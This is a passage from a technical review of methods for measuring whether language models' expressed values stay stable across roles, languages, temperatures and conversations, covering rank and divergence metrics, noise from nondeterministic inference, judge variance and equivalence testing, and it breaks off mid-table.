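Unrelated rankings have an expected correlation of zero, and $\bar\rho = 0$ gives $W = 1/m$, so the chance level of W is 0.50 for two conditions, 0.25 for four and 0.14 for seven. Didenko and colleagues use W to compare rankings across four roles, seven themes, two languages and two temperatures, so the same W can reflect different levels of agreement. A W of 0.51 would mean an average correlation of 0.35 across the four roles, but only 0.02, or practically no agreement, across the two languages. Reporting $\bar\rho$ and the number of conditions alongside W keeps readers from treating these results as equivalent.

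In an exploratory test of emotion and personality traits (not values), Trhlik and colleagues found that W over five deployment contexts averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.90. With a chance level of 0.20, the same conversion gives average correlations of about 0.58 for the mean W, 0.20 for the lowest and 0.88 for the highest. Taken at face value, the W of 0.36 would therefore make that trait's ranking look much more stable than it was.

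W depends only on order, so any transformation that preserves the order within each condition leaves it unchanged. This is useful in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which ranks attacks on neural networks, because the result does not depend on the unit of measurement. In a study of values, however, it means that W does not detect changes in level. Didenko and colleagues report that the order of models held across roles, topics, languages and temperatures even when absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, much like the first three models in the example.

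Trhlik and colleagues found something similar within individual models. When they asked models to choose between pairs of 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same when the context changed, but the implied exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

Position bias can also inflate W. If the counted option is in the same position in every item, each model's position bias adds a fixed amount to its score in every condition, which helps keep the models in the same order.

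### Measuring changes in individual answers

Averaging scores before comparing them can hide changes that go in opposite directions on different items. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the answers to each item first and averaging afterwards.

**Jensen–Shannon divergence** measures how far a model's probabilities for the possible answers have moved. If $P$ and $Q$ are the answer distributions in two conditions and $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$ is their average, then

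$$D_{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike that divergence, it gives the same result when $P$ and $Q$ swap places. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

The measure can detect a change before the model's preferred answer switches. If the probability of supporting a policy falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still supports it, but the divergence is 0.09. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 switches the preferred answer, but the divergence is only about 0.001.

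*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) extends the idea to more than two distributions. It finds the central distribution with the smallest average divergence from the others, then reports their average distance from it. On a question with two options, a complete reversal scores about 0.46 on this scale, not 1. That maximum matches the square root of the divergence calculated with natural logarithms, so the paper's figures are not directly comparable with results from the formula above.

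Jensen–Shannon divergence does not show the direction of a change and ignores the order of the answer options. On the PVQ-40, a model that is certain of its answer both times gets the same score whether it moves from "very much like me" to "like me" or to "not like me at all". The measure also requires answer probabilities, which commercial providers rarely reveal, so researchers often have to estimate them by asking the same question many times.

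**Root-mean-square (RMS) change** measures the typical size of a movement, whatever its direction. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, use it to study factual question answering, not values, but the formula carries over. If $\Delta_{ik}$ is the change in the score on item $i$ under change $k$, there are $K$ changes and $R$ is the largest possible change on the scale, then

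$$r_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\Delta_{ik}}{R}\right)^2}.$$

Squaring stops increases and decreases from cancelling. It also means that a model whose score moves by the same amount under every change counts as unstable, as it should. (The table at the start of this section applies the same formula to three models under one change.)

Omar and colleagues average $r_i$ over all prompts to get $\bar r$ and test whether the result exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$, with

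$$t = \frac{\bar r - \varepsilon}{\mathrm{SE}(r)},$$

where SE is the standard error. Their main analysis uses a tolerance of 0.05, and they repeat it with 0.01 and 0.10.

This test can show that a model is unstable, but not that it is stable. One of their measures tracks how much the meaning of a model's answers changes when a prompt is reworded. GPT-5.4 scored 0.057 on the 16 prompts from one dataset, which was not significantly above 0.05. It scored 0.056 over all 96 prompts, which was significantly above 0.05. The model was no less stable on the larger set, but that set had enough prompts to detect the excess. A researcher who wants to claim stability has to show that the plausible range for $\bar r$ lies below the tolerance.

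RMS change can also hide one bad condition among several good ones. If four conversation topics each move a score by 0.02 and a fifth moves it by 0.20, the RMS change is 0.09. That is within a tolerance of 0.10, even though the fifth change is twice the tolerance. Because the definition of stability covers every change in the set, reports should give the largest change alongside the RMS change.

**The flip share** is the simplest of the item-level measures. For $N$ items,

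$$F = \frac{\text{number of items whose answer changes at least once}}{N}.$$

Suppose a model picks autonomy over tradition in 14 of 20 scenarios as an adviser and in 14 of 20 as an agent. Its choice switches from autonomy to tradition in three scenarios and from tradition to autonomy in three others. The mean-level shift is zero, but the flip share is 0.30 because the model's actions differ from its advice in six of the 20 scenarios.

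The flip share rises with the number of conditions. If each new condition has an independent 5% chance of changing an answer from its baseline, 23% of items will have flipped at least once after five conditions and 64% after 20. A flip share therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the number of conditions. The flip share also gives a move from 0.52 to 0.48 in an answer's probability the same weight as a move from 0.99 to 0.01, so it is useful to report Jensen–Shannon divergence alongside it.

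### The first large comparison

In *Stick to your Role!*, the founding study of value stability in language models, Kovač and colleagues gave the PVQ-40 questionnaire to 21 models from six families after short conversations about chess, grammar, history, jokes or poetry. A second copy of the model played the user, and a fixed opening message such as "1. e4" or "Tell me a joke" set the topic. After the two copies had exchanged three more messages, the researchers asked the model the 40 items, each as a separate continuation of the same conversation, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

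For the rank-order stability measure, each model played either 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction or 50 real people, such as Marilyn Monroe and Nelson Mandela. The rankings therefore compare personas played by one model, not different models. With five topics, five random seeds and 40 items, this took 60,000 queries per model for the fictional characters and 50,000 for the real people. For ipsative stability, the models played no persona, and the measurement took 10,000 to 12,000 queries.

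Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was the most stable model on all three tests. Its rank-order stability was 0.43 for fictional characters and 0.50 for real people, and its ipsative stability was 0.84. Kovač and colleagues cite human rank-order figures of 0.57 from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 from age 20 to 28. Every model scored lower than both, even though a chat about chess is a far smaller disturbance than eight years of early adulthood. As the study acknowledges, this comparison can show that a model's values are less stable than a person's, but not that they are as stable. Mixtral's ipsative score was higher than the human figures of 0.66 and 0.59, but nobody tested it against anything comparable to those eight years.

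When the conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, Mixtral's rank-order stability for fictional characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, but its ipsative stability hardly changed. Together, the two measures showed that the personas kept consistent priorities across topics but became less distinct from one another. Kovač and colleagues confirmed this by comparing each persona with the profile the model produced when it was not playing anyone. The personas moved closer to that neutral profile as the conversations got longer.

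The study also tested whether the questionnaire scores predicted behaviour. Each fictional character had ten silver coins and met beggars from several fictional races. In the more stable models, characters with higher scores for benevolence and universalism gave more, and those with higher scores for power and achievement gave less, as expected. But the links were weak. Even for Mixtral, the correlation between benevolence and donations was below 0.3, so a stable questionnaire score does little to predict how a persona will act.

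Newer models have since replaced all 21 models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so the scores don't describe any current system. The method doesn't depend on the models, and its main lesson about measurement had already appeared in the group's 2023 paper. In that paper, Kovač and colleagues compared six models on all three kinds of stability, using five text formats such as chat, Python code and LaTeX. The models played no personas, so the rank-order figures in this table refer to the order of the formats and of the answer-option permutations.

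| Model | Mean-level change (average size of $d$; lower is more stable) | Rank-order stability | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 0.95 | **0.50** | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 1.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Upstage Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Upstage Llama 65B | 0.97 | 0.32 | **0.49** |
| OpenAssistant 30B | **0.38** | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

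A different model ranks first in each column. Zephyr is the oddest case, since it comes second on mean-level change and last on both of the others. One likely reason is that Cohen's $d$ divides by the spread of the scores. If a model's answers vary widely when the options are reordered, the spread is large, which makes $d$ small and the model look more stable than it is.

OpenAssistant's win is also suspect. In a separate experiment, the researchers told models to attach great importance to particular values and measured how far the scores for those values rose above the rest, out of a maximum of 1. OpenAssistant scored at most 0.20, compared with 0.68 for both versions of GPT-3.5. A model that barely responds to a direct instruction about values will probably not respond much to a change of text format either.

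### Evidence that large models are consistent

Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in the same year as *Stick to your Role!*. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They then tested whether models took the same stance across rewordings of a question, different questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and versions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were relatively consistent on all four tests. They were also at least as consistent as human participants on the two tests that people took, which covered rewordings and related questions.

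On related questions about US topics, average inconsistency was 0.19 for Llama 3 70B and 0.29 for people, out of a maximum of about 0.46. This comparison may favor the model because Moore and colleagues could use the probability Llama 3 gave to each answer, but counted a person's answer as 0 or 1. An undecided person who answered two related questions differently would get the maximum score, while an equally uncertain model might give probabilities near 0.5 for both questions and score close to zero.

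The average also combines topics with very different scores. Llama 3 scored about 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, which is close to a complete reversal. Some of the inconsistency on euthanasia may be reasonable, since a person can accept it morally and still oppose legalising it.

The two studies can both be right because they changed different things. Moore and colleagues varied the question and asked it without any earlier conversation, and they note that long conversations might change models' behaviour dramatically. Kovač and colleagues kept the questions the same and varied the conversation before them. Their lowest scores also came from models playing dozens of personas, which Moore and colleagues did not ask their models to do. The best model had an ipsative stability of 0.84 without a persona, which fits reasonably well with the idea that large models are consistent.

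The choice of metric probably explains another disagreement. Kovač and colleagues found that every instruction-tuned or chat-tuned model had higher ipsative stability than its base version (the model before that tuning). Moore and colleagues mostly found the reverse. Llama 3, for instance, was about 60% more inconsistent across related questions than its base version. A base model that is unsure of everything could produce both results. If its probability of supporting a policy shifts from 0.52 to 0.48, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is tiny and the model looks consistent. But Kovač and colleagues recorded only the most probable answer, so the same shift would change the recorded answers and the order of the values. Reporting both the flip share and the divergence for the same answers would test this explanation.

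### Which metrics to report

The right metric depends on the decision it supports. Someone choosing between models needs to know whether the models will rank the same way in use as in the test, so rank-order stability or W is the natural choice, along with the gaps between the models' scores. In the opening example, a buyer who wanted the model most supportive of autonomy would choose correctly among the first three in either role. Among the other three, the buyer would pick the wrong model for one of the roles, but it would score only 0.02 below the right one.

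An audit of a single model needs the signed shift for each value, the RMS and largest changes with a tolerance, and the flip share. It doesn't need the model's rank, because if an assistant starts to favour autonomy in 20% more of its cases when it acts as an agent, the change affects its users whether or not competing models have shifted too. Ipsative stability is worth adding when the model has to weigh several values against each other. A developer of simulated populations needs both ipsative stability and the rank-order stability of the personas, since Mixtral's characters kept one while losing the other. Studies that follow a model through a long conversation or a training run also need measures of the path, such as total variation over turns, drift magnitude and drift time.

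Combining these measures into one stability score would make the result depend on how they are weighted. Suppose the score is the average of W and one minus the RMS change. The first three models in the example then score 0.90 and the other three 0.49. If W gets a weight of 10% instead of 50%, the scores become 0.82 and 0.89, so the order reverses even though the data are the same.

Omar and colleagues found the same difficulty in real models, though again with factual questions. Among eight open models, rewording a prompt changed the meaning of Gemma-4-E4B's answers the most and Qwen3.5-9B's the least. But the probability Qwen3.5-9B gave its own answers changed the most. A combined score could rate the two models as about equally robust, although they fail in different ways and would need different remedies.

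A short list of separate results takes little more space than a composite score. For the move from adviser to agent, an audit might report that the share of autonomy choices fell from 0.70 to 0.55, exceeding the tolerance of 0.10, and that 5 of the 20 scenarios flipped, 4 towards tradition and 1 towards autonomy.

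## Telling real instability from measurement noise

The audit found that the share of autonomy choices fell by 0.15, but only five scenarios changed, four towards tradition and one towards autonomy. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. So although the drop exceeds the tolerance, it is weak evidence that the change of role lowered the score.

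A score can change for at least four reasons unrelated to the model's values. Any test contains a small sample of the scenarios its author could have written, and a different sample would give a different score. Rewording the prompt can also change the score. In a study cited by Didenko and colleagues, 15 of 25 tasks from ordinary benchmarks (not tests of values) had pairs of paraphrased prompts that ranked the same models in roughly opposite orders. Repeated runs of an identical request can give different answers, and two judges can score the same answer differently. In training experiments, results also vary between seeds, and in tests of a live service, the endpoint can change.

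Each kind of noise shrinks only when the researcher takes more samples from its source. Running the same 20 scenarios a thousand times would give a very precise score for those scenarios but almost no information about how the model would behave in a new one.

### What repeated runs are worth

GYROval shows how large this problem can get. Its data file has 225 rows because one of the 224 scenarios appears twice by accident. Most models answered every row 30 times, giving 6,750 answers each. But a model that picks the autonomy option in one run of a scenario nearly always picks it in the other 29, so those runs add little information.

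The design effect, a formula from survey research, measures the loss. If each item has $n$ runs, then

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n-1), \qquad N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\text{number of answers}}{\text{DEFF}},$$

where $\rho$ is the intra-cluster correlation, a measure of how much more alike two answers to the same item are than two answers to different items. At $\rho = 0$, another run is worth as much as a new item. At $\rho = 1$, it is worth nothing. The median $\rho$ among GYROval's models was 0.985, so the design effect is 1 + 0.985 × 29 ≈ 29.6, and the 6,750 answers are worth about 228 independent ones.

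Suppose one of these models picks the counted option 65% of the time. Treating all 6,750 answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±1 percentage point, while using the effective sample size gives ±6 points. A shift of 3 points would therefore look conclusive only if the answers were treated as independent. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends averaging the runs of each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages. The correct standard error can be more than three times the one researchers usually report, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations.

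Repeated runs are more useful when answers vary between runs, but most of the benefit comes from the first few. If $\rho$ were 0.5, five runs of 225 items would be equivalent to 375 independent answers, and 30 runs to 435. The total could not exceed 450 (225 divided by $\rho$), however many runs were added.

### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

At temperature 0, a model always chooses the most probable next token, so identical requests should produce identical text, but live services often return different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch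 changes the order in which it adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user can see or control. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses. In a Thinking Machines Lab test cited by Didenko and colleagues, 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts.

Sending one request at a time does not always remove measurement noise. Many servers use prefix caching, storing their calculations for the opening part of a prompt and reusing them when a later prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of caching on 80 multi-step tasks with tools, at temperature 0, with a fixed seed and a batch size of one. Without caching, repeated runs matched in every token and probability. With caching, Qwen2.5-7B behaved differently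 on the cached and recalculated paths in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision and 82.5% at 4-bit precision. These tasks did not measure values, but a stability test that asks 40 questions after the same conversation relies on the same kind of reuse. Mixing baseline and changed requests in random order keeps the state of the cache from differing systematically between the two conditions.

These numerical differences matter most when a decision is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they hardly affect token probabilities near 0 or 1 but have a significant effect between 0.2 and 0.8. A dilemma with two defensible options may well put a model in that middle range. Even so, the effect on short answers seems modest. *DailyDilemmas* put 100 dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo five times at temperature 0, and the number of times the model chose a given side had a standard deviation of about one.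 In GYROval, the median model gave the same answer in about 99.5% of runs and the least consistent one in 91.7%. Small differences can grow more in long answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how a rounding difference early in a reasoning model's output can lead to a different chain of thought.

Researchers who run an open model themselves can remove most of this noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents a serving mode whose calculations do not depend on batch size, but deterministic output slows inference. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that required it slowed the whole batch, cutting throughput by 56%. Customers of hosted models generally can't choose a deterministic mode.

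Temperature 0 can also distort the measurement, as Miller warns. Suppose a model gives the autonomy option a probability of 0.55 in every scenario as an adviser and 0.45 as an agent. At temperature 0, its score falls from 1 to 0, even though the probability differs by only 0.10. A drop in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 would leave the score at 1. A better default is to run each item a few times at the temperature users will get.

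### GYROval's noise floor and stability ceilings

GYROval scores models on two axes from research on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from sacred to secular values, and the other from obedient to emancipative ones, which include autonomy and equality. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it picks the secular or emancipative option. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models in English at temperature 0, and also tested 11 of them in Russian and at the temperature their developers recommend. On both axes, the models' rankings agreed across roles, themes, languages and temperatures more than chance would predict, as measured by Kendall's W.

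To find the noise floor, one study randomly split the runs from a single condition into two halves and compared their scores. The median difference was 0.000 and the largest was 0.0013. Switching to Russian moved scores by an average of 0.029 on the emancipative axis and 0.036 on the secular one, both more than 20 times the largest difference between halves.

That comparison rules out only one of the four kinds of noise. At temperature 0 the two halves are nearly identical, so almost any change to the text will exceed the noise floor it sets. Exceeding that floor doesn't show whether the scores changed because of the language or because of one particular translation. Comparing two independent Russian translations would give a more informative floor for a language test, and comparing two paraphrases would do the same for a role test.

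A noise floor applies to the size of a change. The equivalent for correlations is the stability ceiling, the highest score that a perfectly stable model, or set of models, could obtain on a given test, which can be well below 1. GYROval uses different scenarios for each role, with only 28 per role on each axis, so two roles could rank the models differently just because one set of scenarios suited certain models. Didenko and colleagues estimated the ceiling by moving scenarios between roles at random, in matched groups, 800 times. This removes any real link between role and ranking but preserves the noise caused by having few scenarios. For temperature, where both conditions use the same scenarios, they compared random halves of the runs.

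| Change | Axis | Observed rank correlation | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Sacred–secular | 0.989 | 1.000 | 99% |
| Temperature | Obedient–emancipative | 0.966 | 1.000 | 97% |
| Role | Obedient–emancipative | 0.653 | 0.798 | 82% |
| Role | Sacred–secular | 0.347 | 0.559 | 62% |

Changing the models' role changes their ranking more than noise can explain. On the sacred–secular axis, none of the 800 reshuffles produced a correlation as low as the observed one. But even perfectly stable models would typically have reached a correlation of only 0.559, so measurement noise accounts for part of the gap between the observed correlation and 1.

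Some of the other results are easy to misread without the ceilings. On the sacred–secular axis, the correlation across themes was only 0.413, but the ceiling was 0.436, and 29% of the reshuffles fell below the observed correlation. With 16 scenarios per theme, perfectly stable values could produce a correlation this low. The correlation between English and Russian on the same axis was much higher, at 0.791, but clearly below its ceiling of 1.

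The ceiling for temperature is probably a little too high, because it comes from the nearly identical runs at temperature 0 and leaves out the randomness that a higher temperature adds. Some of the missing 1% to 3% may therefore be noise.

Small samples of scenarios also add noise to individual models' scores. With 28 scenarios and a true share of 0.65, the standard error is about 0.09. Even if role made no difference, a model's highest and lowest scores across the four roles would differ by about 0.19 on average. The median difference in GYROval was well above that on the emancipative axis, at 0.349. T-Pro's difference on the secular axis was only 0.179, so it isn't evidence that T-Pro's values depend on its role.

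### Counting answers or counting scenarios

Didenko and colleagues tested the effect of language separately for 11 models on two axes, 22 tests in all. At the usual 5% level, about one of these would be significant by chance, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. They did the analysis twice.

| Unit of analysis | Observations per comparison | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
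|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | About 3,200 per language | 12 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Scenario | 112 pairs | 2 of 22 | 0 of 22 |

Both rows use the same data. Counting answers shows that several models respond differently to these particular scenarios and translations, and that more runs would not change the result. Counting scenarios tests whether the shift would probably appear in new scenarios too. The claim that a model's values change in Russian requires the second analysis, which doesn't support it for any of the 11 models.

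The results don't rule out an effect of language, either. Ten of the 11 models moved in the emancipative direction, which suggests a small shared shift. But all the models read the same translation, and two had given identical answers in English, so these are not 11 independent pieces of evidence. GYROval is also small for this purpose. According to Miller's calculations, detecting a shift of 0.03 typically takes around 1,000 items.

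### A position habit can look like stability

Didenko and colleagues conclude that the ranking of models stays largely the same under all four changes. However, they never swapped the order of the options in their main test, and the option they counted came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios they could classify. Some of the agreement between rankings could therefore come from models favoring an option because of its position.

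Suppose that, on content alone, model A would choose the emancipative option 60% of the time as an adviser and 66% as an agent, while model B would choose it 64% and 62% of the time. B ranks first as an adviser, and A ranks first as an agent. Now suppose that A also tends to pick the second option, which adds 10 percentage points to both of its scores. A now scores 70% and 76%, so it ranks first in both roles and the ranking looks stable. Neither the noise floor nor the stability ceiling can detect this bias, because it is equally present in both halves of the runs and in every reshuffle.

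A pilot study that swapped the options found no substantial effect of order, but Didenko and colleagues no longer have a record of how many items and models it covered or how large the effects were. The second option was also slightly longer and more hedged than the first, and either feature might attract some models more than others. But position cannot be the whole explanation, because the models were clearly responding to something in the scenarios. The average share of counted choices was 0.573 when models acted as agents and 0.797 when they judged someone else's behaviour.

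The shifts within each model are therefore more credible than the stable ranking. A constant bias toward the second option mostly cancels when a researcher subtracts a model's score in one role from its score in another, but it still affects the ranking. The team plans to rerun the test on some of the models with the options swapped. Until then, its rank correlations may overstate how stable the models' values are.

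### Splitting the noise by source

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a way to plan a study around several kinds of noise at once. It divides the variance of the scores between its sources, then predicts how much noise would remain with more items, wordings or judges. For a study that compares models, the noise in each model's average score relative to the others is

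$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_p n_j n_r}.$$

Here $n_i$, $n_p$, $n_j$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of items, prompt wordings, judges and runs. The term $\sigma^2_{mi}$ is the variance that arises because different items favour different models, and $\sigma^2_{mp}$ and $\sigma^2_{mj}$ are the same for wordings and judges. Everything else, including variation between runs, goes into $\sigma^2_e$. If $\sigma^2_m$ is the real variance between models, the generalizability coefficient is

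$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_\delta},$$

which is 1 when the differences between scores contain no noise. A judge who is equally strict with every model doesn't appear in the formula, because strictness of that kind leaves the differences between models unchanged. It would matter if the researcher wanted to report an absolute level.

Suppose a pilot study gives $\sigma^2_m = 1$, $\sigma^2_{mi} = 6$, $\sigma^2_{mp} = 0.1$, $\sigma^2_{mj} = 0.4$ and $\sigma^2_e = 4$, and the budget allows 150 judge scores per model.

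| Items | Wordings | Judges | Runs | Noise variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 150 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Of the four ways to use the budget, repeated runs are the worst and three judges on 50 items is the best. The three-judge design also requires only 50 answers from each model instead of 150. One way to reach a coefficient of 0.80 would be to use 100 items, two wordings and three judges, which would require 600 scores. With one wording and one judge, the coefficient could not exceed 0.67, however many items were used.

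Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, reaches a similar result with simulated ratings of language learners' requests. Five runs of one judge with one prompt raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls split between two judges and two prompts raise it to 0.88. Estimates from a pilot also need caution. With only three judges in this example, the estimated variance in their strictness was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

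The best way to spend a measurement budget depends on the task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score on a safety benchmark, and prompt wording less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with no judge, differences between questions contributed about 80%. Using three judges and three wordings on the safety benchmark cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. A design at 120 times the cost cut it by only another 5%. Messing recommends running a small pilot that combines every factor likely to vary, then spending on the largest sources of noise.

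### More items cannot make judges agree

In studies of free text, the formula's term for disagreement between judges about particular models deserves particular attention. This disagreement is separate from differences in how strict the judges are in general. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the questions in MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, and score the answers. Four of the models ranked Qwen 2.5 7B last, while Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself joint first. Adding more questions would measure this bias more precisely but would not reduce it.

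Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out what this means for the size of a test. With one judge, as the number of items grows without limit, the coefficient approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mj}}.$$

This limit follows from the formula, but its value depends on the judges and the items. Anand estimated it from 350,000 judgements of general answer quality, in which nine judges assessed 42 combinations of models and prompts. On MT-Bench questions, the limit was 0.60 for the full set of judges, which included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, it was 0.798, just under the conventional standard for reliability. Reaching that standard with 30 items took five judges. On three other sets of questions, the limit for current judges was between 0.83 and 0.93.

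Anand's study did not measure values, but the result applies to stability tests because Anand treated the same model under different prompts as separate systems. Suppose a model writes longer, more formal emails when it acts as an agent, and one judge tends to read formality as deference to tradition. That judge will report a shift towards tradition however many emails it reads. A stability study must use the same judge before and after the change, which cancels out the judge's general strictness but not its reaction to the new style.

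One fairly cheap remedy is to rotate the judges, as Zhu and colleagues do, so that each scores an equal share of the answers. With five judge scores per question, a single judge chosen at random picked a different top model from the full panel 51% of the time. Rotation cut this to 20% with the same number of scores. The other remedy is to have judges compare answers instead of rating them, which also reduced disagreement in Kim and colleagues' study of value scores. When Anand's judges chose the better of two answers, the limit for a single judge rose to 0.986, although this estimate comes from only 11 systems. Position bias then became the larger problem. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so each pair needs judging in both orders.

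A high reliability coefficient from one judge with one prompt cannot show that the judge is sound. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated a standard coefficient of internal consistency for a judge that got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. The coefficient was 0.522, compared with 0.523 for perfectly correct verdicts on the same answers. It reflected the set of answers and was almost unaffected by the judge's errors.

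A noise floor of exactly zero is also suspicious. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated judgements were at first identical to the originals because an intermediate service had saved the first response and returned it again. The response identifiers revealed this, so researchers should record them.

### Setting a tolerance and testing for stability

The results of Omar and colleagues showed that a test may find no significant change because it is too small to detect one. Someone who wanted to report stability could almost guarantee that finding by using only five scenarios.

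An equivalence test assumes there is a change at least as large as a tolerance $\varepsilon$, set by the researcher, unless the data rule out a change that large in either direction. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$.

Suppose a model answers 400 scenarios as an adviser and again as an agent. It switches from autonomy to tradition in 22 and from tradition to autonomy in 18, so its share of autonomy choices falls by 0.01. The standard error is about 0.016, and the 90% interval runs from −0.036 to +0.016. This interval fits within a tolerance of ±0.05 but not ±0.03, so the model passes only with the wider tolerance. Now suppose another model answers only 40 scenarios and switches twice in each direction. Its share doesn't change, but the interval is roughly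 ±0.08, so the model fails with a tolerance of ±0.05. It may be stable, but 40 scenarios are too few to show it.

The number of items needed depends on the tolerance and on how many answers flip. If a share $p_d$ of the answers differs between the two conditions and the true average change is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires

$$n \approx \frac{8.56\,p_d}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives the same formula with 6.18 in place of 8.56. With the smaller constant, each of the two one-sided tests has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance that both pass is only about 60%.

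If 10% of answers flip, a tolerance of 0.05 requires about 340 scenarios and a tolerance of 0.02 requires about 2,140. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of scenarios required. If the true change isn't zero, the test requires even more.

Singh studies compressed models, which developers often describe as equivalent to the originals on tests of knowledge and reasoning. None of the 16 such claims that Singh audited rested on a numerical tolerance set in advance. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had exactly the same accuracy, they got different questions right. An equivalence test covers only the average change, so a report on values also needs to give the share of answers that flipped.

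Researchers have justified their tolerances in several ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters usually disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points because the groups of models it compares are 30 to 48 points apart. That reasoning suits a buyer choosing between models, since a shift of 5 points could not move a model from one group to another. It is less relevant to auditing one assistant to find out how many people would get different advice. A tolerance of 5 percentage points allows a net change in one conversation out of 20.

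A change can be statistically significant and still fall within the tolerance. *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles in English and Korean, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points for the difference between languages. Four models showed a significant difference, but none was larger than 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test. In such a case, a study of values should report both results, since a reader with a stricter tolerance may reach a different conclusion.

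When there is no obvious tolerance, a researcher can follow *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) and report the smallest tolerance the data would support, which is 0.036 for the model with 400 scenarios. Readers can then compare it with their own requirements, and nobody can accuse the researcher of choosing a tolerance after seeing the results.

If a model passes on four conversation topics and fails on a fifth, the researcher can claim stability for the four, as long as they also report the failure on the fifth. The number of scenarios also limits these claims. GYROval has 112 on each axis, so if 10% of a model's answers differed between English and Russian, the smallest tolerance the model would have an 80% chance of meeting is about 0.09. That is more than twice the average shift that Didenko and colleagues observed, so their test has too few scenarios to confirm or rule out a language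 effect as small as the one they observed.

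## Testing stability across roles, settings and long conversations

After setting a tolerance and measuring the noise floor, a researcher can test whether context changes a model's expressed values. In the basic experiment, every model answers the same set of items in every context.

### Crossing contexts with items

The list of contexts should come from how people use the model. For the assistant that advised the music student, the list might include giving advice, drafting an email, managing an inbox as an agent and answering after a long chat about something else. The items should have identical wording across contexts wherever possible, unlike GYROval's scenarios, which differed between roles.

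The experiment also needs two controls: an empty context, where the model receives only the item, and a filler context, where it first receives unrelated text as long as the context under test. Suppose a model picks the autonomy option in 70% of scenarios with an empty context, 66% after a page about gardening and 58% after a page about family duty. The family page lowered the share by 12 percentage points, but the gardening page lowered it by 4, so only about 8 points come from the subject of family duty. It's best to use several fillers, since any one of them may have its own effect.

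With several models, the score of model $j$ in context $c$ splits into parts:

$$s_{jc} = \mu + a_j + b_c + g_{jc} + e_{jc}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is how far model $j$'s average lies from it, $b_c$ is how much context $c$ shifts all models equally, and $e_{jc}$ is noise. The interaction, $g_{jc}$, is the extra shift that context $c$ causes in model $j$. The table gives the share of autonomy choices for two hypothetical models.

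| | Advice | Email drafting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
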